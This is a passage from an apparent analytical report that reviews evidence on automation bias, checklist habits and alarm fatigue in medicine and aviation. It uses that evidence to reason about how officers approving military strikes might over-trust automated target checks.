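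A wrong rating can mislead people as much as a missing mark. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so we can't tell how well they would have done alone. The two groups differed almost entirely on the cases where the suggestion was wrong, so experience probably gives some protection, but not immunity. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study with manipulated mammograms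 in which senior radiologists still made a biased decision in about one case in six, even with a heatmap of the areas behind the AI's output.

The strongest evidence against this comes from routine breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44 percent less reading work. The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds in women who had been given the all-clear. If the software's silence had caused radiologists to miss many more tumours, interval cancers should have been more common with AI, but there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with it and 1.76 without it.

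This is compatible with the reader experiments, which deliberately used many cases that the software got wrong. Those experiments measure how much harm each failure does, while MASAI measures the net result when failures occur at their natural rate. Anyone deciding whether to keep a checking program needs both measurements. The second is much harder to get for targeting, because the people who approve strikes lack the follow-up a hospital gets when a woman returns with a cancer it missed.

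### Looking but not seeing

Alberdi and colleagues suggested two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have cut their search short when they saw no mark, or they may have found the abnormality, felt unsure about it, and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. Telling people to look harder would help only in the first case.

In a similar lapse, which psychologists call "looking but not seeing", someone opens the right information and still makes the error. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing everything they needed to reject it.

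The prescribing experiment contains signs of this. The interruption appeared only while a student was viewing the drug reference, so it also shows who opened the reference. In the scenarios with wrong alerts, 116 of the 120 students opened it, compared with 84 when there were no alerts. But 92 of those 116 missed the dangerous medicine, and 69 left out the safe one. Many had probably looked up only the medicine named in the false alert, which linked directly to its entry, and that would explain why they missed the dangerous one. It is harder to explain why 69 left out the safe medicine, since the reference gave them no reason to.

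Eye tracking in the study by Taib and colleagues showed that readers' eyes came to rest on the image 0.44 times a second for cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 times without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that reduced searching led to the undetected tumours. That may be part of the reason, but the 6 percent drop in how often readers' eyes came to rest seems small when the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Some readers may well have looked straight at a tumour and judged it differently because the AI had not marked it.

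*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) found that readers were more accurate with AI on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, which summarises the results, reports that readers using AI spent longer looking at the tumours and covered less of the breast overall. This is an efficient way to search as long as the marks are in the right places, but a tumour with no mark lies in the part of the image that readers now tend to skip.

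A machine's output can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined how trainee radiologists revised their assessments after seeing AI output. Some who changed a rating said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When trainees changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The researchers suggest this may be "passive reassurance". An approver who feels more certain after seeing a green tick may likewise have learned nothing new about the building.

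Showing people the machine's reasoning does not necessarily help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer from a language model often did no better on their second attempt at a diagnosis, even though they tended to rate these answers as neutral or poor. Reading the model's full reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to say how strong the effect was.

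All this makes approvers harder to supervise. A headquarters can record whether an officer opened the target folder and how long it stayed open, but it can't tell from that record whether the officer took anything in.

### Doctors with flawed advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since far surpassed. The researchers gave one group the model's unaltered recommendations and gave the other group a version with errors inserted into three of the six.

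Physicians with unaltered AI advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, so the loss among those who read the flawed recommendations was probably larger than the average. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial shows only that flawed advice is worse than unaltered advice. Physicians with no advice might also have scored about 73 percent.

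Specialists have done better at catching a model's mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented statements in 6.5 percent of AMIE's responses. They usually identified these, and cardiologist and model together made fewer errors overall. In one case, the model stated that a heart scan showed a feature that the scan report never mentioned. A cardiologist can catch that by comparing the statement with the report. The unlisted clinic is harder to catch this way because it appears in neither the list of protected sites nor the program's output.

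A language model can also explicitly pass a flawed plan. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) describes a treatment plan that GPT-3.5 wrote for a dangerous brain infection in a patient with HIV. Two of its recommendations could have seriously harmed the patient, but GPT-4, when asked to assess the plan, replied that it "appears comprehensive and well-informed". Both models are long out of date, and this is a single example. But a doctor who did not specialise in infections would have had little reason to doubt that assessment, and an approver who is not an imagery analyst has similarly little reason to doubt an automated check that passes a target.

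### Whether skill declines with long use

People may get worse at a task if they stop practising it because software does it for them. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez discusses a Polish study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so a change in the patients or the workload could also explain the fall.

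*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent, which are not significantly different. For the seven less experienced doctors, they were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, the third rate was no better than the first, so the AI helped these doctors while it was on but produced no lasting improvement.

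The Norwegian trial is better evidence than the Polish study. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors only just excludes a loss as large as the Polish one, though the two studies counted different growths. The Norwegian doctors averaged only about 130 examinations with the AI, and several years of use might have a different effect. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Officers who join a headquarters after the software arrives may never practise without it, and neither study includes anyone like them.

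### From prescriptions to targets

Telling people to double-check does not ensure that they do it well, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to strike approval. The students had a clear instruction to check and a reliable reference to check against, but most of them still missed the error. Military doctrine that automation does not replace human thinking amounts to much the same instruction, but approvers usually lack such a convenient reference.

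The effect is unlikely to be the same size for people who approve strikes, because it depends on how many errors people would catch without the software. The students caught half because the errors were unambiguous and the handbook could settle any doubt. An approver has no comparable reference, and the closest is the list of protected sites, which the software has already searched. Suppose careful officers with only the folder would notice an unlisted clinic in 5 cases out of 100. Trusting a silent check could then make them miss at most those five. The effect could be far larger for errors that are visible in the folder, such as photographs of buses attached to a target labelled as a missile store.

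Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in real work. Every prescribing scenario contained one, and half or more of the women in the breast-reading experiments by Alberdi, Taib and their colleagues had cancer. Participants may therefore have caught more errors than they would in everyday practice, because people who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking. Lyell and colleagues note that people are more prone to automation bias when the automation is highly accurate. An approver who has seen several hundred correct clearances in a row may therefore look less carefully than the students did.

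The students' decisions couldn't hurt anyone, though, and people may take more care when theirs could. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of real patients whose heart tracings a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and about a tenth of the patients received unnecessary drugs. Students obeyed a false alert much more often, in 64 percent of scenarios, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The clinicians could also examine their patients in person, while someone approving a strike can't examine the target that way.

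## Cockpit checklists and warnings that did not sound

Airline pilots can check most things themselves because the switches and gauges are within arm's reach, and they quickly discover many of their mistakes. People who approve strikes have neither advantage, so if automation can weaken checking in a cockpit, it can probably do so in a headquarters too.

### From checking to reciting

Most crews set up the aircraft from memory and then use a checklist to confirm the key steps, as Boorman (2001), a Boeing employee, explains in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*. One pilot reads out an item, such as the flaps (wing panels that extend to give more lift at low speed), and the other looks at the setting and says what it is. The checklist provides a second look, so it adds very little if the pilot answers out of habit.

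Degani and Wiener (1990) studied this routine for NASA in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*. They watched 42 crews at one US airline on 72 flights, without telling the crews what the study was about, and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. They began by looking at how easy the printed card was to read, but came to think that the main problems were the ideas behind checklists and the social pressures around them, which led some pilots to misuse the list or ignore it. Pilots read the normal checklist on every flight and do not always take it as seriously as an emergency checklist, which they seldom need and where they know a mistake could cause an accident.

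With repetition, experienced pilots can also come to move from one checklist item to the next with "minimal mental engagement", according to the aviation safety magazine AeroSafety World (2008). *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes what this might be like. A captain glances over a panel of six switches and two dials, and everything seems to be in its usual place. The first officer reads out "Pressurization?" and the captain looks at one dial and answers "Set." After takeoff the cabin fails to pressurise. A warning horn sounds, but the pilots know it as the takeoff warning and do not recognise what it means, and they lose consciousness. The Flight Safety Foundation, which published the article, notes that a very similar accident happened in 2005 to a Helios Airways Boeing 737, which flew on automatically until it ran out of fuel over Greece.

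Dismukes and Berman (2010) counted such lapses for *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*. Berman sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and tried to record every departure from procedure, however small. He saw 899, or 15 per flight, of which 194 involved checklists. In nearly half of those 194, either a pilot answered an item without looking at it, or the crew set each switch as they came to it on the checklist instead of setting them all beforehand. Either way, there was no second check of the item.

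Crews caught only 18 percent of the 899 deviations. Late flights had no more deviations than other flights, so haste doesn't explain most of them. Berman may have undercounted, because the crews could see him sitting behind them and he couldn't tell whether a pilot who looked at a gauge had read it.

Dismukes and Berman still put the error rate at probably well under 1 percent of opportunities. One airline's checklists had 197 items, each with several ways to go wrong. But even a low rate produces errors when people repeat a task often enough. If officers had to make one check on each of 1,000 targets, and one time in 200 they ticked it without looking, five targets would go forward without that check.

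### Checklists that a computer fills in

A computer can make sure that nobody skips a checklist item. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a NASA experiment that compared two computerised checklists with a paper one. Twelve two-pilot crews from one US airline flew a realistic series of short flights in a simulator. The researchers randomly assigned four crews to each checklist and gave all the crews a day of training. Segal (1994) reused the video recordings for *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, which describes the design in detail.

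With the "manual-sensed" checklist, a pilot touched each item on a screen, and the computer then checked whether the crew had done it and turned the item amber if they had not. With the "automatic-sensed" checklist, the computer checked everything it could as soon as a pilot opened the list and showed completed items in green. It could sense about 70 percent of the items, leaving the pilots to handle the rest and any sensed items that were unfinished. An approver who opens a target folder with most of the ticks already in place is in much the same position as pilots using the automatic-sensed checklist.

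In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) analysed the decision whether to shut down an engine in a test scenario. Just after the last takeoff, an engine-fire warning flashed for nine seconds and went out, and no other instrument showed a fire. Birds had damaged both engines, and the right one was producing very little thrust. Mosier treated a shutdown as the wrong choice.

| Checklist | Who confirmed each item | Crews that shut down an engine | Observer's rating for communication and decisions (out of 5) |
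|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | The pilots | 1 of 4 | 3.88 |
| Manual-sensed | A pilot, then the computer | 2 of 4 | 3.83 |
| Automatic-sensed | The computer, for about 70% of items | 3 of 4 | 4.3 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 25 percent of crews using the paper checklist and 75 percent of those using the automatic one shut down an engine. The percentages make the results seem firmer than they are, because each group had only four crews. If the same four crews would have shut down an engine with either checklist, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the automatic group about a quarter of the time. One of the three crews that shut down an engine with the automatic checklist also restarted it immediately.

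The automatic group may not have done worse overall. An experienced pilot who watched every flight from inside the cockpit rated that group highest. Segal points out that landing quickly might be a better measure of success than keeping both engines running, and that five of the six fastest crews had electronic checklists. This evidence is also weak, because eight of the 12 crews had electronic checklists and about four of them would be among the fastest six by chance.

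Crews whose checklists were more automated discussed fewer pieces of information about the emergency, though Segal found no difference in how much crews talked overall. The crews that kept both engines running discussed more information. Mosier and colleagues concluded that people gather less information when they rely on the checklist rather than the instruments for the state of the aircraft, and thought that working from memory had the same effect. This is plausible and fits the medical experiments, but a sample of 12 crews is too small to establish it.

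The experiment also provides little evidence about false clearances, because a fire warning misled the crews, rather than an item that the computer had wrongly turned green. Later work may not have filled this gap. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) tested a newer design with 12 commercial pilots in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, but they left complacency and automation bias out of the study.

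Pilots usually have better reason to trust a green checklist item than approvers have to trust a green tick beside a target. The cockpit computer senses the current position of a switch or flap, while targeting software compares records that may be years old.

### A fire warning that pilots believed

In an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and Heers published in 1998, pilots accustomed to cockpits with computer displays flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During the flight, the system that reports engine problems gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could show whether an engine was on fire.

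Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, Aviation Today reports. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had broken a rule that they themselves thought was right, though one might defend them on the ground that a fire is urgent and a crew can manage without one engine. This was a commission error, in the terms used earlier. The closest equivalent in targeting is an officer who accepts the label "missile store" without looking at the photographs, rather than one who trusts a check because it raised no warning.

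The pilots' memories were also unreliable. When they explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This is a problem for anyone investigating a mistaken strike, because an approver may sincerely recall seeing military vehicles in an image that showed none.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and it may simply mean that conscientious people both feel responsible and check things. Making approvers sign for a strike may therefore do little to improve their checking if they do not already feel responsible.

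### Detroit and Madrid

On 16 August 1987, the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 prepared to take off from Detroit in an MD-80 airliner. According to Boorman's summary, they completed the after-start checklist, but mistakes in communication and in finding their way around the airport distracted them as they taxied. They did not set the flaps, and they skipped the taxi checklist, which would have reminded them. The first officer then read the before-takeoff checklist, which had no item for flaps. A warning should have sounded when they tried to take off without the flaps set, but the warning system did not work, for reasons that investigators could not determine. The aircraft took off almost stalled, hit obstacles and crashed, killing 154 people on board and two on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, gave the probable cause as the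 crew's failure to use the taxi checklist.

A very similar accident happened at Madrid on 20 August 2008, when Spanair Flight 5022, an MD-82, tried to take off without its flaps set for takeoff. Again the warning did not sound. Dismukes and Berman (2008) discussed the accident two months later in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, alongside the Detroit crash and a third case from August 1988, in which a Delta Boeing 727 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth after its crew failed to set the flaps and its warning system also failed. Dismukes and Berman also counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that were mainly due to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a task that was critical to the flight and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

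The crews in these accidents may have over-trusted the warning, or they may just have forgotten to check. A crew that expects a horn to sound if the flaps are wrong has less reason to look at them, and may take silence as confirmation. But a pilot also needs a cue to start a routine checklist, such as a spoken command or the sight of the runway, and AeroSafety World warns that interruptions and distractions are a threat at that point. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found memory failures in 75 of 1,299 incident reports sampled from a NASA database. They attribute such failures to how memory normally works in routine tasks, not to a lack of skill.

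Forgetting seems to explain the Detroit crash better than over-trust does. The crew had been distracted and had left out a whole checklist, and people who have forgotten about the flaps are unlikely to be thinking about the flap warning. Over-trust is still hard to rule out completely, because years of flying with a warning system might make pilots less careful without their noticing. Testing this would require comparing crews who had a warning with crews who knew they had none. A single crash can't provide that comparison, and Dismukes and Berman's brief account of Madrid doesn't settle the question either.

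Removing an automated check to make people more careful might help a crew that relies too much on the warning. But a crew that has forgotten to set the flaps would be no more careful without the warning, and would lose its last chance of a reminder.

The pilots heard no warning, just as they would have heard none if the flaps had been set correctly and the warning had been working. When an automated target check raises no alert, the person approving the strike likewise can't tell from the silence alone whether the check found no problem or failed to work.

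Another weakness of the before-takeoff checklist at Detroit was that the crew could complete it properly without discovering that they had skipped the checklist before it. In targeting, an analyst can similarly follow every step of the civilian-harm estimate without learning that nobody looked for a clinic.

### Accidents prevented and feedback

Checklists and warnings have probably prevented many accidents, but crashes that did not happen are difficult to count. Boorman tried to estimate how many more an electronic checklist would have prevented. Two Boeing employees examined 81 accidents involving airliners with two-person cockpits between late 1978 and 2001. For each, they estimated the chance that a checklist error had occurred and the chance that an electronic checklist would then have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two figures and added up the results. An accident with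 a 75 percent chance of a checklist error and an 80 percent chance of prevention would count as 0.6 of a prevented accident.

The estimated number of accidents prevented was 15.2 for the Boeing 777's checklist, which senses many settings automatically and brings up the right emergency checklist when something fails. It was 8.3 for a simpler electronic checklist without those features, and 19.5 for a version that would also alert the crew if they had not finished the takeoff or landing checklist. By this estimate, automatic sensing and the link to the aircraft's fault messages nearly double the benefit.

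In one of the accidents Boorman describes, at Houston in 1996, the captain of a DC-9 skipped a checklist item about the hydraulic pumps, so the flaps and landing gear did not extend normally. This time the warnings did sound, but the pilots were too busy controlling the aircraft to work out what they meant, and they landed with the wheels up. Everyone got out safely. An electronic checklist would have stopped at the item the captain missed. At Detroit, it would have kept showing the taxi checklist, with the flaps marked as incomplete, when the first officer wanted the next one.

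Boorman admits that the two employees were not impartial. A more basic problem is that they asked only which past accidents an electronic checklist would have prevented, not whether it might cause new ones by making pilots less attentive. Their estimate is therefore good evidence that computers can catch forgotten steps, but it does not show that over-trust is harmless. The same would be true of a military study of which past mistaken strikes a new program would have stopped.

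Pilots also get feedback from the aircraft, and approvers have no equivalent. On the 60 flights that Dismukes and Berman studied, crews caught 14 of 18 errors involving the panel that controls the autopilot. Such an error can soon show up in the aircraft's course or height. But crews caught only one of 113 cases in which a pilot left out a required verification. Dismukes and Berman suggest that people catch more errors when the consequences are easy to see, and leaving out a verification usually has no visible consequence.

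Pilots therefore learn more about their flying than about their checking from fast feedback. In a sample of just over half the flights, 89 percent of the deviations had no noticeable effect except to weaken the safeguards slightly. A pilot who skips a check and lands safely may conclude that the check was unnecessary, and an approver who skips one may conclude the same if no one complains about the strike.

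## Why people override warnings they see too often

Most of the errors described so far happened when a warning failed to appear, but people also dismiss warnings that do appear. After seeing many warnings that were false or unimportant, people respond less to new ones. Researchers call this alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue when the warnings are messages on a screen. In targeting, an officer who has dismissed dozens of useless flags may also dismiss the one about a hospital.

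### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen. The hospital had tried to limit sounds to the important alarms, but there were still 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

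Four nurses with doctorates then examined 12,671 alarms for six types of heart rhythm disturbance and judged 88.8 percent of them false. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can produce a signal that resembles a dangerous rhythm. One patient generated 45 percent of these alarms, so the overall rate may be a poor guide to a typical patient's. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, at least 79 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

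Many true alarms needed no response either. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 were true. Of those, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds or more, the length at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who ignored every alarm for this rhythm would have been right nearly every time but would have missed those 12 episodes, which occurred in six patients.

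Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure nurses' reactions, so their figures show why fatigue might develop but not that it did. They also recount a patient's death, widely publicised in 2010, at a prestigious medical centre. The monitor had given several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal officials concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

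Newer equipment has not solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from monitors that patients wear. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff in some hospitals deliberately disabled alarms because past alarms had exhausted them. This count doesn't show how large the effects were, but it is a poor result for devices meant to alert staff to patients who are getting worse.

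### Overload or learning

One explanation for alarm fatigue is overload. People receive more messages than they have time or attention to sort, so they miss some that matter. In an extreme case, the pilots at Houston were too busy flying to work out what their warnings meant.

The other explanation is that people learn from experience that most warnings are wrong. Psychologists have found that people tend to act on a signal about as often as it is right, which they call probability matching. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, the program raised 114 flags, of which 16, or 14 percent, were right. An officer who investigated 14 percent of the flags, chosen at random, would check 16 flags and on average find about two of the 16 wrong targets that the program had flagged.

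The two explanations suggest different remedies. More staff would help overloaded officers but would do little for those who have learned to disbelieve the flags.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to test two explanations, overload and desensitization. Desensitization means that people respond less to a message simply because they have seen it many times, whether or not it is right. The study counted useless alerts as part of overload because someone has to read and dismiss them. It therefore can't fully separate overload from learning that alerts are often useless, but it can test whether repeated exposure alone is enough to make people respond less.

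The records covered about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given one. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, so being busy in general did not seem to matter.

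Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six new reminders from the month they were introduced. If exposure alone desensitized people, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. It followed that pattern for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

These results support overload and learning over simple exposure, but not decisively. Nobody assigned the clinicians to receive more or fewer alerts. Ancker and colleagues also couldn't judge more than a million alerts one by one, so they used repetition as a rough sign that an alert was useless. The six new reminders were few compared with the thousands the clinicians already received each year, so exposure may have lowered their response before the new ones arrived. A randomised study that they cite supports simple exposure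 instead. In that study, doctors' response to on-screen notices about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

A German survey, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is also evidence against exposure as a cause of alarm fatigue, though it is weak because only 70 nurses took part.

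People who have stopped believing in warnings may not feel tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician said staff did not rely on their system's alerts because the alerts were ineffective, "so there's no fatigue involved there". If a commander asked officers whether the warnings were wearing them out, those who no longer read them might also say no.

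### Choosing how sensitive the checker should be

Whoever sets up a checking program has to decide how suspicious a target must look before the program flags it. Suppose the program measures the distance from each target to the nearest site on the protected list. If it flags only targets within 50 metres, it will miss a hospital whose recorded position is 200 metres off. Widening the distance to 500 metres will catch that hospital, but it will also flag many legitimate targets in any town.

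The table shows three settings for the program in the invented example, where 20 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. The last column assumes an officer spends ten minutes on each flag.

| Setting | Flags | Flags that are right | Targets cleared | Wrong targets cleared | Hours to review the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20 | 10 (50%) | 980 | 10 (1.0%) | 3 |
| Original | 114 | 16 (14%) | 886 | 4 (0.45%) | 19 |
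| Strict | 411 | 19 (4.6%) | 589 | 1 (0.17%) | 69 |

With the strict setting, a clearance is strong evidence that a target is sound, but more than 95 percent of the warnings are false. With the loose setting, officers have good reason to take each warning seriously, but the program clears half of the wrong targets. False warnings can easily outnumber correct ones because only 20 targets are wrong, while 980 are sound and could be flagged by mistake.

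The strict setting looks best if officers stay equally careful at every setting. If ten minutes gives an officer an even chance of spotting an error, as assumed earlier, reviewing the flags would stop five wrong strikes with the loose setting, eight with the original and nine or ten with the strict one. Moving from the original to the strict setting takes about 50 more hours, or 33 for each additional wrong strike stopped. A headquarters that can spare the officers should be willing to spend that time.

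But officers may not stay equally careful when 19 out of 20 flags are false. If their chance of spotting an error in a flagged target falls from 50 percent to below 42 percent, they will stop fewer wrong strikes with the strict setting than with the original one, despite spending more than three times as long. With the loose setting, they could spend nearly an hour on each of the 20 flags in the 19 hours that the original setting requires. If they then caught nine of the ten errors among those flags, they would stop nine wrong strikes, compared with eight under the original setting. They would still miss the ten wrong targets that the program cleared, unless someone checked those too.

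The best setting therefore depends on how officers respond to it, which nobody can predict from the program's accuracy alone. No setting gives both believable warnings and trustworthy clearances unless the program gets better at telling wrong targets from sound ones.

Hospital monitors could avoid some false alarms by using more of the data they already collect. The patient who generated 45 percent of the alarms studied by Drew and colleagues had a weak heart signal in six of the seven available recordings but a strong enough one in the seventh. Software that used all seven could have avoided many of the false alarms. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, gives a similar example in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* A monitor may warn that a patient's heart is beating 200 times a minute when the patient's blood pressure has not changed, a combination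 that is physically impossible. A program that compared the two readings could suppress the false alarm without missing a real emergency.

A target checker might likewise compare the protected-site list with recent images. This would help only if the images were independent of the list. They would not be if, for example, software had labelled them using the same database.

### A 39-fold overdose

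Also in 2013, staff at UCSF's children's hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills instead of one. Wachter interviewed everyone involved and made the case central to his book *The Digital Doctor*. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) confirms the overdose.

The boy, in hospital for a colonoscopy, had a rare immune disorder and took one 160-milligram pill of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. According to Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, a pharmacist asked the doctor to change her first order to a dose of 160 milligrams, and the doctor typed in 160. But the ordering program had kept the unit from her first order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It multiplied 160 by the boy's weight and calculated a dose of 38½ pills, which most accounts round to 39.

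The program warned the doctor of an overdose, and she dismissed the warning. It then warned the pharmacist, who did the same. Wachter says doctors at UCSF received 30,000 such alerts a month and pharmacists 160,000. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports that the system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor one, so nothing marked this warning as exceptional. Seegert also reports Wachter's view that the staff saw the number they expected and missed the unit.

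The order then went to a $7 million dispensing robot, which packed all of the pills. Wachter says in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that in earlier days, a technician would have poured the pills from a big jar and probably stopped about halfway to ask the pharmacist what was going on.

The pills reached a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward. The dose seemed high to her. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Then she scanned the bar code on the first pill, and the system showed that she needed 38 more. The boy swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care.

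Each person had some reason to trust an earlier step. The doctor was entering a correction the pharmacist had requested, so she probably felt sure of the number. Lean Blog's interviewer recalls from the book that the pharmacist knew the doctor was good and supposed the dose belonged to some new protocol. Wachter told Gabriel Perna in *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015) that the nurse reasoned the order must already have passed through a robust safety system. The nurse later said that "the system around me kept giving me signals that it was right".

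The bar code was the most misleading of these signals. At that stage, the scan tests only whether the nurse is giving what the doctor ordered and the pharmacist approved. It can't show whether the order makes sense, so when the order is wrong, a successful scan confirms the error. The nurse took the successful scan to mean that the order was right, just as an approver might take "no match" to mean "no civilians".

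Her position is closer to that of the crew who release a weapon than to the approver's. A program that checks whether a missile's coordinates match the approved target would pass them even if that target were wrong. The approver is more like the pharmacist, who received a correct warning and had the authority to stop the order.

Alarm fatigue is a plausible reason for the two dismissals, but this is one case, and Wachter reconstructed it after everyone knew the outcome. The doctor might have dismissed the alert even if she had seen few others that month, because she thought she knew the dose. The confusing dosage unit and the nurse's unfamiliar surroundings also mattered. Wachter says hospitals are far safer with computers than without them.

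### Justified and habitual overrides

Clinicians dismiss most of the drug warnings they see. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found a similar range, from 46 to 96 percent.

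Many of the overrides counted in these rates are sensible. An override is justified if the person has read the warning and has a good reason to think it doesn't apply, for instance because the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. It is habitual if the person clicks the warning away without considering it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) cautions against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue or unsafe care, since they may also reflect duplicate messages or known exceptions.

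Researchers have tried to separate good overrides from bad ones by having experts review patients' records. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes such a review at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians who overrode the most drug interaction alerts and examined eight overrides by each. They judged 68 percent of the 496 appropriate, while the rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29 percent in one study of alerts about kidney function to 100 percent for allergy alerts among outpatients in another.

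An override can be appropriate by this standard and still be habitual. In the example with 114 flags, an officer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 98 times, or 86 percent of the time. That officer would also send all 16 of the flagged wrong targets forward, yet a reviewer might find the 86 percent impressive.

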